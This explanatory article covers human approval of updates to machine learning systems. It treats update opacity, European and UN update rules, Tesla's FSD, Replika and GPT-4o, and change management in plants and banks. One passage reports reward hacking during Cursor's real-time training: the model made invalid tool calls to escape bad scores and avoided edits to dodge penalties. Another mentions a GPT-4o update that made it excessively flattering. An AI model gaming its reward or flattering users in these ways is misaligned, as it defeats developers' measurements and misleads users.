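# Human approval of updates to machine learning systems that the approver cannot inspect

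## What changes when a learned model is updated, and who is asked to approve it

Human approval of machine learning updates means that a person or organisation must agree before a change to the learned behaviour of a system already in use takes effect. Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting it to examples instead of writing out rules. It is used in products such as diagnostic tools, driver-assistance systems, industrial controllers and programming assistants. Makers keep updating these products after sale, largely because the world changes and no longer matches the training data. Laws, contracts and company rules often require a person to approve these updates.

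An *approver* is anyone who must say yes to an update, from the homeowner who taps "install" to the agency that authorises a medical device. An *update* is any change to the system's learned behaviour. It may come from retraining on new data, fine-tuning (a shorter round of training on top of an existing model), learning that continues while the system is in service, or edits to the system's stored instructions and memory.

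### How training sets the weights

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. An image or a sentence enters as a row of numbers. The network multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a fixed function. It repeats this through many layers to produce an output. The designers choose the layout of the layers but not the weights, which usually start as random values and number in the billions in large models.

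Training sets the network's weights. A program feeds the network a batch of examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and calculates for each weight whether a slight increase or decrease would have reduced the error. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the better direction and moves on to the next batch. The combined values of all the weights determine what the finished network can do. Researchers call such a model *sub-symbolic*, meaning that its knowledge is stored in numerical weights rather than in rules or sentences that a person can read.

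Often no single output is correct, so developers use reinforcement learning. They give each action a score, called a reward, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring actions become more likely. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a report by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, engineers at the AI code editor company Cursor, gives an example. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. If the developers want a suggestion to appear only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it, they can set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which equals p − 0.25 and is positive exactly when p is above 0.25. Cursor's real reward is more complicated but follows the same principle. The developers write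 only the reward, and training adjusts the weights until the model behaves roughly as if it had a rule for when to show a suggestion. The engineers presume that the model forms some internal estimate of p, and leave that "up to the optimizer", the routine that adjusts the weights.

An update usually trains the existing weights further on new material. For comparison, suppose a machine's ordinary control code shuts it down above 80 degrees, and the maker changes the 80 to 90. An engineer asked to approve the change can read that one line and state its whole effect: the machine will now keep running between 80 and 90 degrees, and its behavior at every other temperature will stay the same. The engineer can then check whether the bearings tolerate 90 degrees.

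Suppose a neural network makes the shutdown decision from several dozen sensor readings, and the maker retrains it on last winter's data. The new file differs from the old one in millions of weights, mostly by tiny amounts. For example, one weight goes from 0.0312 to 0.0309. No change means anything alone, because each weight can affect the response to many different inputs. The engineer could read the complete list of changes and still not know whether the machine now stops at 80 degrees, at 90, or at 80 only when the humidity is low.

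A small change to a model's training can cause a large change in its behaviour. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) collects findings that adding new data to a training set sometimes lowers a model's overall accuracy, or its accuracy for the group it already served worst. It also reports that even showing the same examples in a different order can produce a substantially different model.

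The difficulty remains even when the maker intends only one narrow repair. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a May 2026 announcement of a model that carries out programming tasks, describes how the company discouraged the model from calling software tools that do not exist. The developers insert a hint listing the available tools at the point of the mistake and record how it shifts the model's probabilities. They then nudge the weights so that the model gives nearly the same probabilities without the hint. The purpose of this repair fits into a sentence that anyone could approve, but that sentence describes only the change the developers intended, while the product they ship is a new set of weights.

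An approver can read an edit to a model's stored instructions, but the edit's effect depends on the model's weights, so the approver has to guess or test how the model will respond to it.

### How often updates come

Hatherley sorts updating into three regimes, following a 2021 paper by Jenkins and colleagues. In *conventional* updating, the maker retrains the model occasionally, when a user complains or an audit finds a fault, and gathers data for each retraining. *Dynamic* updating adds constant monitoring of performance, with checks for drift and bias, but each update is still a separate operation. In *continuous* updating, new data from use routinely feeds back into training, to improve the model as well as to maintain it. Approval fits easily into the conventional and dynamic regimes because there is a distinct new version to accept or refuse. As updating becomes more continuous, it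 is harder to say when anyone should ask for approval.

According to Cursor's Tab report, most providers give users a new model only with a named release every few months. For Tab, rolling out a version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in March 2026, reported that Cursor was also shipping new versions of Composer, its larger programming model, as often as every five hours, which at full pace is more than thirty versions a week.

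Each Composer cycle began with billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from real sessions. Software turned the users' reactions into rewards, and the training program calculated how to adjust all the weights. Because the new version might be "worse than the previous one in unexpected ways", the engineers ran a set of tests for *regressions*, cases that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. If the scores looked good, the new version went live. In a comparison on live users, edits made by the improved model stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

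The same loop also produced behaviour that nobody at Cursor wanted. The training process at first discarded any attempt that contained an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a bad score. At another point, the model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it did not write. Jackson and colleagues noticed the falling rate of edits through monitoring and rewrote the reward.

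These figures describe Cursor's practice in the spring of 2026. SpaceX bought the company in August and has since renamed the editor Grok Build, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Cursor's newer lead model is a named release. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes it as the result of a long training run with SpaceX's AI division and does not mention training from live use. The five-hour cycle is therefore good evidence of what a company can do with a widely used product, but weaker evidence of what Cursor does today.

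### Update opacity

Hatherley calls the resulting problem *update opacity*. It occurs when experts inspecting a model cannot in general say why the current version gives output y for an input x when a previous version gave a different output z. He builds the definition on two older ones from the philosopher Anders Søgaard. Training opacity is the inability to say how the training data led to the model's weights, and inference opacity is the inability to say why a model turns a given input into a given output. Hatherley treats update opacity as a subtype of inference opacity with a time dimension, because it concerns the relation between two versions. Even a good explanation of how the current version produces its outputs does not show what changed from the previous one.

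Hatherley illustrates the problem with a doctor who uses a diagnostic system. The doctor enters a patient's symptoms and history, receives diagnosis x and acts on it. The supplier then updates the system. When the doctor enters the same information for a second patient, who matches the first in every relevant respect, the system returns diagnosis y. Hatherley calls this kind of change in one system over time *diachronic evolution*. Diagnosis y could still be wrong even though it comes from the newer version, because an update can improve a model overall and make it worse on cases like this one.

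In *synchronic variation*, copies of the same system differ between places at the same time. The doctor works at two hospitals that bought the same system, and each hospital's copy has since been updated with local patient data. Identical patients now get different diagnoses at the two hospitals on the same day. This can happen only if the copies train separately, on different data or on the same data in a different order, so a supplier can avoid it by sending one central version to every customer. Personal AI agents tend to increase this variation. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that continually trains such an agent from what follows each of its actions, including its user's replies. If every user's agent trained only on that user's replies, there would soon be as many versions as users, and people could learn little about one copy by testing another.

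An update can cause problems for users even when the new version is better. People learn from experience when to trust a model. Hatherley cites a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues in which updates made that knowledge less reliable, and the joint performance of person and model fell sharply before it recovered.

One objection is that this holds machines to a double standard, since human experts also change their minds and medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley grants that opacity does harm there too. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, frequent unexplained changes to the advice on protective equipment left doctors confused and distrustful. He answers that a colleague can respond to questions about a change of mind, that small updates alter a model's answers far more abruptly than new knowledge alters a person's, and that a model can influence millions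 of decisions at once. The first argument is weaker for language models, which will produce an explanation on request, although that explanation may not match the computation. The third is the most relevant to approval, because one approval can change the advice in every hospital that runs the model, whereas a consultant's change of mind affects only that consultant's patients.

### Who approves, and what each approver lacks

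The owner of a household device approves an update by confirming a prompt. A plant engineer who knows the industrial process well, but hardly knows the network inside the controller, signs a change form for it. A hospital decides whether to accept its supplier's new version of a diagnostic tool. A regulator authorises changes to medical devices or vehicles before they reach the public. Within an AI company, a release manager decides whether a new version goes out to customers, and a researcher may have to judge whether the model from a training run is good enough to build on.

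Many updates never reach an outside approver. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) point out in *Update Opacity* that this happens under the European Union's AI Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to complete an assessment before sale. The Act requires a new assessment only after a *substantial modification*, a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Much retraining does not meet this definition but still changes how far a user should rely on the output.

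An approver may be unable to judge an update because they lack expertise or because nobody can read the change, and discussions of update approval easily confuse the two. The homeowner cannot judge the line of code that raises a shutdown temperature, but a control engineer can, so the homeowner can rely on the engineer or on an institution that employs engineers. With the retrained controller, even a specialist in neural networks cannot tell from the weights what it will now do differently, although the specialist can run better tests than the homeowner and interpret the results more carefully. The problem is a lack of expertise if the best-qualified person in the world could judge the update, and an unreadable change if even that person could not.

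The homeowner faces both problems, while the AI researcher's main problem is that the change is unreadable. The plant engineer has only part of the expertise needed to judge the tests soundly. The engineer knows which rare combination of readings would wreck the plant, but it is the supplier who understands the training and the test statistics.

Hatherley's original definition, with its "expert humans", describes the unreadable change. Ferrario and Hatherley widen it. On their reading, to "say why" an output changed does not require a full causal account of the update. It requires enough understanding to identify the basis of the difference, communicate it and act on it, and so the same update may be opaque to one user and not to another. They describe three ways in which this understanding can fail:

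- Nobody kept a usable record of the change.
- A record exists, but it lies buried in technical files, scattered across departments, or out of reach in the time available.
- The record reaches the user in a form too technical or too abstract to use.

A clinician in acute care may have access to the documentation but no chance to read it. Better archives, wider access and plainer writing would solve much of this problem, and may be most of what an approver who lacks expertise needs. But people still could not learn the combined effect of a million altered weights from the documentation unless someone had already worked it out. Ferrario and Hatherley also argue that reporting every change would overwhelm users with trivial notices, though they reject both silence and halting updates.

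### What an approval is for

People call for human approval of updates for different reasons. The most obvious is to catch bad updates. The approver must then be able to tell a bad update from a good one at least some of the time, and both deficits make this harder.

Approval can also respect a person's choice. An owner who likes how a device behaves can refuse a new version without understanding neural networks, as long as refusal is a real option and the device keeps working afterwards. It still matters that the owner has some idea of what the update would change, because agreeing to an unknown change expresses trust in the maker more than a preference about the product.

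A signature can settle in advance who will answer for an update's results. But according to *Don't blame me* (2026), moral responsibility typically requires that a person's action caused the outcome and that the person sufficiently understood the situation. In the paper's experiment, people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had one. This is evidence about how overseers feel, and a contract or statute can make a signatory liable regardless. Still, someone who signed off on an update they could neither understand nor realistically refuse is a poor candidate for moral blame.

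Finally, approval slows the process down, which helps even if the approver reads nothing, because any wait gives other people time to find faults. Delay also has the most obvious drawback, since a maker that ships every five hours would have to release less often or collect approvals around the clock. Someone who answers thirty requests a week is also unlikely to give each one much thought.

For the purpose of catching bad changes, the most exact account of what an approver needs comes from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sterz and colleagues. They hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions are met:

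- *Causal power*: the person can intervene in ways that make a difference. For an update, this means being able to refuse it, or to restore the old version after trouble appears.
- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) spells this out as knowledge of the system, its current state, the possible interventions and their consequences.
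- *Self-control*: the person can act autonomously and keep their attention on the task. An exhausted engineer at the end of a night shift may fail here.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to do the job that the role calls for. A release manager whose bonus depends on the launch date may have power, knowledge and a clear head, and still wave a doubtful version through.

Sterz and colleagues note that causal power and access to information often depend on self-control, but not the reverse. Someone can be alert and composed with no button to press and no information to go on. All four conditions are necessary, so strength in one cannot make up for the absence of another. A prompt whose only button reads "install" fails the causal power condition, however well the accompanying notes explain the change.

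Update opacity limits an approver's epistemic access, specifically their knowledge of what will happen if they approve the update. Approval of an unreadable update may still be effective, because Sterz and colleagues note that the access and power required depend on the context. The same oversight may be adequate for a film recommender but inadequate for a ventilator. The main views on approval differ on how much an approver must know about an update, and whether test results or the word of an accountable expert can count as that knowledge.

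## What consumers are asked to confirm

European rules regulate what suppliers must tell consumers about an update more closely than whether consumers must agree to it. Separate rules cover digital services, connected devices and vehicles. They usually require suppliers to notify consumers of a change, sometimes let consumers turn off automatic updates or end the contract, and seldom give them a right to keep the product as it was.

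### Digital services

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) applies to contracts for digital content and services, such as a translation subscription or a companion chatbot. Under Article 19, a supplier may change a continuing service beyond what is necessary to keep it as promised, if it meets these conditions:

- The contract allows such a change and gives a valid reason for it.
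- The consumer pays nothing extra.
- The supplier informs the consumer of the change clearly and comprehensibly.

If the change harms the consumer's access to or use of the service in more than a minor way, the consumer may end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. For such a change, the supplier must give reasonable advance notice, in a form the consumer can keep, of the change's features, its timing and the right to end the contract. The consumer loses this right if the supplier lets them keep the unmodified version at no extra cost and that version still works as promised. The supplier therefore decides whether to offer the old version or let consumers leave.

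The duty to give advance notice of a harmful change works only if the supplier already knows about the harm. Suppose a translation service retrains its model, and average quality rises while translations of Hungarian contracts get worse. The supplier tested only the most popular languages, so it announces only "improved translation quality". A customer who translates Hungarian contracts may have a right to leave but has no reason to suspect it. If the errors come to light six weeks later, the 30 days for leaving have passed.

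The Directive does not cover software that comes with a physical product under the same sales contract, such as the program inside a security camera. That software falls under a related directive on the sale of goods, which requires the seller to supply necessary updates but has no equivalent of Article 19.

### Connected devices

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), most of which applies from December 2027, covers connected products from operating systems to smart door locks. Makers must turn on automatic security updates by default, where applicable, and provide an easy way to opt out. They must also notify users of available updates and let them postpone installation. A recital in the law's explanatory preamble adds that makers should let users approve the download and installation as a final step. The automatic default does not apply to products for professional networks,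 especially in industry, where an unplanned update could interfere with operations.

Makers must also ship security updates separately from functionality updates where this is technically feasible. This lets owners of ordinary software take every security fix without accepting new features.

The separation is harder to maintain for a learned model. Suppose a printed photograph can open a door lock that recognises faces. The maker retrains the network to reject photographs, but the retrained lock also fails to recognise its owner in dim light. The maker cannot ship one change without the other, because the same weights produce both. The update would probably still count as a security update. According to the recitals, such an update may alter a product's functions or performance solely to reduce security risk without becoming a substantial modification. The lock's behaviour may therefore change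 overnight if its owner leaves automatic updates on, but opting out would leave it vulnerable to photographs.

Under another recital, a maker that has released a substantially modified version of a software product may limit security updates to that version. Owners of earlier versions must be able to move to it free of charge and without paying to adapt their hardware or software. Those who stay on an old version because they prefer how it behaves may then stop receiving security fixes.

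### Vehicles

For cars, the main rules on updating are in Regulation No. 156 of the UN (2021). Before an update sent over the air runs, the maker must make the following information available to the vehicle's user:

- the purpose of the update
- any changes it makes to the vehicle's functions
- how long it will take
- which functions may be unavailable in the meantime
- any instructions that help the user carry it out safely

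After the update, the user must be able to learn whether it succeeded and what it changed. Only the item on changed functions directly concerns how the car will behave, and it suits added or removed features better than retraining. A lane-keeping system has the same function after retraining, so a maker could describe the change as "improved lane keeping" without telling the driver how the car will behave on a wet road with worn markings.

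The Regulation's definition of a "vehicle user" includes the owner, the driver, an authorised technician and an employee of the manufacturer, so the person who receives the information may not be the driver. The duty to inform does not include a duty to ask. ICAT's *Interpretation manual for AIS 190* (2024), an Indian testing agency's guidance on a national standard that closely follows the UN text, states that the requirement "does not cover the need for consent". The UN rules require that a car can return to its previous software, or to a safe state, when an update fails or is interrupted, but not when a driver dislikes an update that installed correctly.

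The approval authority mainly reviews how the maker manages updates. It examines the maker's procedures, tests a vehicle of the type to check that the maker follows them, and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The maker must record each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, whether it affects the conditions of an existing approval, and confirmation that it passed the maker's own checks. The maker therefore judges first whether an update needs the authority's attention. When a maker reports a relevant modification, the authority may accept that the vehicle still complies or require a further test report.

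For that first judgement, ICAT's guidance says the maker should consider whether the update might change the outcome of a test from the original approval "under the conditions in which it was conducted". Suppose a retrained emergency-braking system stops at the same distance as before on a dry test track but brakes later for a cyclist at dusk. The maker would find no effect using this check. Other parts of the rules require the maker to assess altered functions and effects on safe operation, so the later braking could still come to light there, provided the maker has found it.

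The manual also calls for a description of each change only down to the level of control design, not the code. This is sensible for hand-written software, because the design expresses the intended behaviour. But retraining a network may change only the weights and leave the design as it was. The description can then be accurate and complete by the manual's standard without conveying how the car's behaviour has changed.

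### A car's release notes

Tesla's driver-assistance system, long sold as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), shows how little of this reaches a driver. According to Tesla's notes for version 12, a neural network trained on video replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving on city streets. EV A2Z's *Tesla replaces Beta moniker in FSD program with Supervised* quotes the release notes for software update 2024.3.10, in which Tesla told drivers that, under their supervision, the system "can drive your Tesla almost anywhere". It would change lanes, choose forks to follow the navigation route, and steer around other vehicles and objects.

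This is a description of what the feature does. It would help someone who had never used it. An owner who already had an earlier version would still not know:

- whether the car will behave differently at a junction it handled well last week
- which situations the new version handles worse than the old one
- how Tesla compared the two versions, over what distance and with what results
- whether the owner can go back

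Tesla could have reported its comparison tests and stated whether owners could return to the previous version, but it could not have listed every situation in which the new version would drive differently.

An update from November 2026 was much easier to describe. Tesla's FSD lets drivers set how far the car may exceed the speed limit. In *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, Afonso (2026) reported that the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, had approved Tesla's request to lower the maximum margin in Europe from 50% to 10%. Where the limit is 100 km/h, the highest permitted setting falls from 150 km/h to 110 km/h. According to the Chinese news report *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (凤凰网, 2026), the margin also resets to zero each time the car starts, other speed-related functions are off by default, and the system is renamed Tesla Assisted Driving. RDW concluded that the changes would not harm how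 the system works or drives, and did not amend the existing approval.

Drivers can understand a change to a setting, such as a lower speed margin, but the same update can also include new weights. If the notice describes only the settings, drivers cannot tell from it whether the weights have changed too.

RDW had much more information than a release note when it first approved the system in April 2026. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, more than 1,000 test runs, and data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe. RDW also required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes a Reuters investigation in which independent researchers said that Tesla had given the regulator misleading safety figures. The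 Dutch infrastructure minister declined to pause or reopen the approval. RDW says it checked how Tesla collected and analysed its data and did not rely on the company's information alone. It withholds some details as commercially sensitive, which limits outsiders' ability to settle the dispute.

American drivers do not have this prior check. As RDW explains, makers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and the supervisory authority checks them once they are in use.

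### Models on the company's servers

A hosted chatbot runs on the company's computers, and the user's device only sends messages and displays the replies. When the company replaces the model, the user has nothing to install and no update prompt to accept. The user also has no copy of the old model to keep using, and may first notice the change when the replies read differently.

Replika is an app in which people talk with an AI companion, sometimes for years and sometimes as a romantic partner. In February 2023 its maker, Luka, removed erotic role play, shortly after Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. De Freitas and colleagues studied the reaction in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), using the update as a natural experiment and then running controlled ones. They found that the change made users feel their companion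 was no longer the same individual. This feeling predicted how much they mourned the old companion and devalued the new one. In further studies, users reported feeling closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend.

The study shows that people can care a great deal about a change in learned behaviour without knowing anything about how the model works. It does not show that users would notice a slight shift after routine retraining, because this update removed a prominent feature. In March 2023 Luka let users return to the January version, but only if they had joined before February.

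OpenAI went through a similar sequence with GPT-4o, a model that many ChatGPT users valued for its warm manner. In April 2025, the company rolled back an update that had made the model excessively flattering. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT menu. Many users protested, and some described it as losing a friend. Within days, the company restored the model, but only for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date.

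OpenAI justified the retirement partly by noting that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure is a poor measure of demand, since free users could no longer choose the model. OpenAI also has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% is still hundreds of thousands of people. Still, a company has a reasonable case against running an old model indefinitely for a small minority, because each model uses computing capacity and needs its own safety maintenance.

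Article 19 would give European customers only limited help in such cases. The Directive's recitals call for an objective assessment of whether a change harms the use of a service, based on the service's nature and purpose. A subscriber to a general-purpose assistant who misses its old tone may find such harm hard to prove. A Replika user would have a better argument, because the app is for companionship. But even a user who succeeds gains only the right to cancel, which means losing the companion altogether.

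### Approval as choice

The best argument for consumer confirmation is that consumers know better than the maker whether a product still suits them. A Replika user could prefer the January version without knowing which weights had changed. If consumers can decline an update and keep a working product, the maker also has a reason to avoid changes they would dislike and to explain the ones it makes. On this view, consumers who confirm an update are saying only that they are willing to have it, not that it is technically sound.

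A right to delay also adds some safety. Suppose an update introduces a fault that appears once in 10,000 trips. A driver who makes two trips a day would expect to meet it about once in 14 years, so could never discover it by careful observation. RDW counted nearly 40,000 Teslas using the system in the Netherlands by the summer of 2026. At two trips a day each, those cars would encounter the fault about eight times on the first day. A driver who waits a week can benefit from the experience of those who update immediately, as long as some drivers do so and somebody recognises the faults and makes them public. RDW's monthly reports would help drivers who wait only if the authority published what it learned or acted on it.

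The dispute over Tesla's speed margin shows how refusal can work without technical understanding. Germany had said that it would support EU-wide approval if Tesla renamed the system and limited the margin to 10%, according to 凤凰网, and Tesla's November update did both. Member states may vote on 15 December, according to *Q&A* (2026), a briefing from the European Transport Safety Council. The German government could object to cars travelling at one and a half times the speed limit without inspecting the network, and it had leverage because Tesla wanted its vote. A single owner has much less to bargain with. Germany's demand also concerned a setting that anyone could read, and it could not have made the same demand about a regression that nobody had found.

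Consumers also have to decide whether to install an update before they have used it. Replika's users discovered what they had lost by living with the new version. For learned behaviour, a right to return to the old version after a trial would usually be worth more than a right to refuse the new one unseen.

In practice, refusing or reversing an update often leaves the consumer worse off than the unwanted change would. The owner of the face-recognition lock has to accept a known security hole to avoid a change in recognition. According to Tesla's owner's manual, refusing updates can make some features inaccessible and limit the company's ability to service the car, and owners cannot revert to an earlier version. For digital services, Article 8 of the Directive relieves the supplier of liability for defects that result solely from a missing update, if the supplier told the consumer about the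 update and the consequences of not installing it. This is fair when the update only repairs a fault, but if it also introduces another, the consumer has to bear one of the two, whatever rights product liability law may give them later.

Makers could avoid some of these drawbacks by supplying security fixes for the previous version for a few months after each major release, or by keeping an old hosted model available for a fixed period with the end date announced at the start. Both measures cost money. Supporting several versions also means testing each security fix several times, and it gives attackers more versions to probe. Even a few months would let consumers compare the versions on their own tasks before committing to one.

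Letting users refuse an update is harder to justify when other people bear the risk. A driver who could refuse the November update would keep the option of travelling at 150 km/h where the limit is 100, and other road users would share the danger without having a say. User preference is a good reason to keep an old version of a companion available, since its manner of speaking mainly affects the person who talks to it. It is a much weaker reason to keep an old version of a car's braking or speed control on public roads.

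## Sign-off in industry, and the case for freezing the model

When someone changes how a chemical plant runs, the plant's workers and neighbours bear much of the risk. Industrial rules therefore require the operator to examine a change before making it and to decide who may authorise it. This works well for a new valve or a line of code, because someone can describe what the change will do. Nobody can describe what a retrained model will do in the same way, so industries have looked for something else a person can approve. Some set limits on what the model may do, some rely on independent reviewers, and medicine regulators have proposed to stop models in critical applications from learning while in use.

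### Management of change in process plants

Section 1910.119 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (2020) applies to workplaces that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine. Its paragraph (l) requires written procedures for *management of change*. Before anyone changes the process's chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must address:

- the technical basis for the change
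- its impact on safety and health
- any modifications to operating procedures
- the time period the change needs
- the authorisation it requires

The employer must also train the affected workers before the process restarts. Under the rule, the employer chooses the approver. A non-binding appendix suggests that one authorised person with a checklist may be enough for a minor, well-understood change. A complex change may need a hazard evaluation and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments.

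The procedures need not cover a "replacement in kind", meaning a replacement that satisfies the design specification, such as a new pump of the same model. A pump's specification largely determines how it will behave. A retrained network can behave differently from the old one even though its inputs, outputs and layout are the same, so it fits this exemption poorly, though an employer might be tempted to apply it. The appendix also counts computer program revisions among the changes employers must manage.

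Suppose a neural network reads 40 sensors on a chemical reactor and proposes settings, which the operators usually accept. The plant switches to a new catalyst, and the supplier retrains the network. In trials, the new version proposes feeding in 440 kg of raw material an hour, up from the 400 kg the old version proposed.

An engineer can check that setting by hand. If each kilogram releases 540 kilojoules as it reacts, the reactor produces 60 kilowatts of heat at the old rate and 66 at the new one. The reactor runs at 65°C, and its cooling system removes 1.6 kilowatts for each degree the cooling water is below that temperature. Water at 15°C removes 80 kilowatts, enough for either rate. On a hot day, when the water is at 25°C, it removes only 64, enough for the old rate but not the new one. The engineer can therefore approve 440 kg an hour on condition that the water stays below 23°C.

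Approving the retrained network is harder, because it means accepting in advance whatever the network will propose in every other situation. The engineer can complete only part of the change form:

| Field | What the engineer can write | What nobody can read from the update |
|---|---|---|
| Technical basis | The catalyst changed, and the supplier retrained the network on data from the new one | Why the new weights lead to 440 instead of 400, and what else they changed |
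| Safety and health | The reactor's known hazards, and the results of trials and simulations | Which combinations of readings lead to a setting that the cooling cannot handle |
| Operating procedures | How operators accept, reject or override a proposal | Which of the operators' habits for spotting a bad proposal no longer work |
| Time period | The installation date, the length of the trial and the date of the review | Nothing, unless the network goes on learning, in which case the change has no end date |
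| Authorisation | Names, roles and dates | Nothing, but the signature also covers the gaps in the other fields |

Testing can narrow these gaps but not close them. Even if each of the 40 sensors had only two possible readings, there would be about 1.1 trillion combinations, and a simulator that ran a thousand a second would take 35 years to try them all. Most would never occur in practice. An engineer who knows the plant can pick out the few hundred that matter most, which a specialist in neural networks could not do alone.

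The engineer can also restrict the network. The US rule already requires employers to record safe upper and lower limits for quantities such as temperature, pressure and flow. According to the appendix, operators may adjust the process within those limits, but going outside them requires review and approval. A few lines of ordinary code can hold the network to the same limits and use the heat calculation to reject any feed rate the cooling cannot match. The engineer can read and sign those lines, and they remain valid however often the supplier retrains the network, as long as the plant stays the same. But they guard only against dangers someone has foreseen. The network could still swing the feed rate up and down within its limits until a valve wears out.

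The appendix also warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent. It recommends setting a time limit and then restoring the original conditions. A plant that kept the old network's file can easily reload it, but in this example the old network was trained on data from the old catalyst and no longer fits the process.

### Machines that keep learning

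European law sets a similar kind of limit for machines that learn. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It has special requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy. Their control systems must:

- keep the machine within its defined task and movement space
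- record data on safety-related decisions, which the law requires for one year after collection
- allow people to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe

The maker's risk assessment must cover hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale and could arise from the machine's intended evolution. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. A warehouse robot could therefore learn a quicker route between shelves, but it could not learn to drive too fast for its safety scanner to stop it in time.

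Under this approach the maker and any outside assessor examine the limits before sale, and the machine may then change within them without a new approval. This suits hazards of position, speed and force, which are easy to state and measure, but it suits recognition much less well. If a camera system is meant to stop a saw when it sees a hand, for example, the dangerous error is failing to see the hand, and nobody can write a simple limit that rules this out.

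According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, a third party must assess safety components before sale if they have self-evolving behaviour and use machine learning to ensure a safety function. Retraining that the maker planned from the start falls outside the Regulation's definition of a substantial modification, so the assessor's approval depends heavily on how well the maker predicted the machine's later learning.

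It is not settled whether "self-evolving" includes a model that learned only in the factory. Cristal Standards (2025) argues that it does, because the unpredictability comes from training, whether or not training continues after sale. The safety concern is reasonable, but the Regulation's references to a "learning phase" and an "intended evolution" better fit a machine that keeps changing. If the narrower reading prevails, makers will have a strong incentive to freeze their models, since a frozen model would fall outside this category of compulsory assessment.

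The Regulation also requires that a machine be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely and that it collect evidence of any modification. A log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale must cover five years. After an accident, an inspector could learn from these records which version was running, but not how its behaviour differed from that of the previous version. A file of weights does not meet the Regulation's definition of source code, which is software written so that it is "unambiguous and understandable to humans".

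Makers of such machines were also due to come under the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act. As the law firm Cooley (2026) explains, most of these rules no longer apply directly to machinery under an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's provisions on human oversight, quality management, logging, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until these requirements apply, possibly for as long as 18 months, new machines need to meet only the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements.

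### Independent validation in banks

Banks have long used statistical models to decide who gets a loan, and large banks separate the people who build a model from the people who approve it. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the non-profit research centre drew up with a group of banks, describes how this works. The developers document their data and design choices and submit a finished model. A separate team of validators examines whether the design suits its purpose, how the model performs under various scenarios, and how the bank plans to monitor it in use. If the validators disagree with the choice of training data, for example, the developers may have to redo much of the work. Many banks therefore let the validators comment during development, while keeping the formal review independent.

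American regulators call this critical review "effective challenge". The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued by the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators in April 2026, states that reviewers need expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. These closely match three of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight: knowledge, fitting intentions and causal power. A plant engineer who relies on a supplier's own tests may have the standing to refuse an update but lacks independent expertise in the model.

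Independent reviewers can make up for an approver's lack of expertise, but some updates are unreadable even to experts. With a traditional credit score, a validator can often see what an update does. If the penalty for a missed payment rises from 20 points to 25, the validator can work out the effect on any application. A machine learning model, by contrast, may combine hundreds of inputs in ways that differ from one applicant to the next. The Federal Reserve's guidance allows for this by noting that examining a model's theoretical construction may be important in some cases, while interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical in others.

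Some of the banks in FinRegLab's group require developers to build a simpler, traditional model as a benchmark. Validators then ask whether the complex model performs well enough to justify being harder to explain. If it doesn't, the approver can reject it for that reason, an option the plant engineer's change form lacks.

The rules on changes to existing models have become looser. In 2011, the regulators said that material changes should also go through validation. Their 2026 guidance mentions the frequency and scope of changes only as factors that affect when and how a bank validates its models. The regulators now generally expect a bank to validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need may start sooner if it limits the model's use or monitors it more closely.

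The guidance is not binding either. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, states that failure to follow it will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism. Regulators can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The bank's own policy therefore mainly determines whether a retrained credit model needs a new sign-off.

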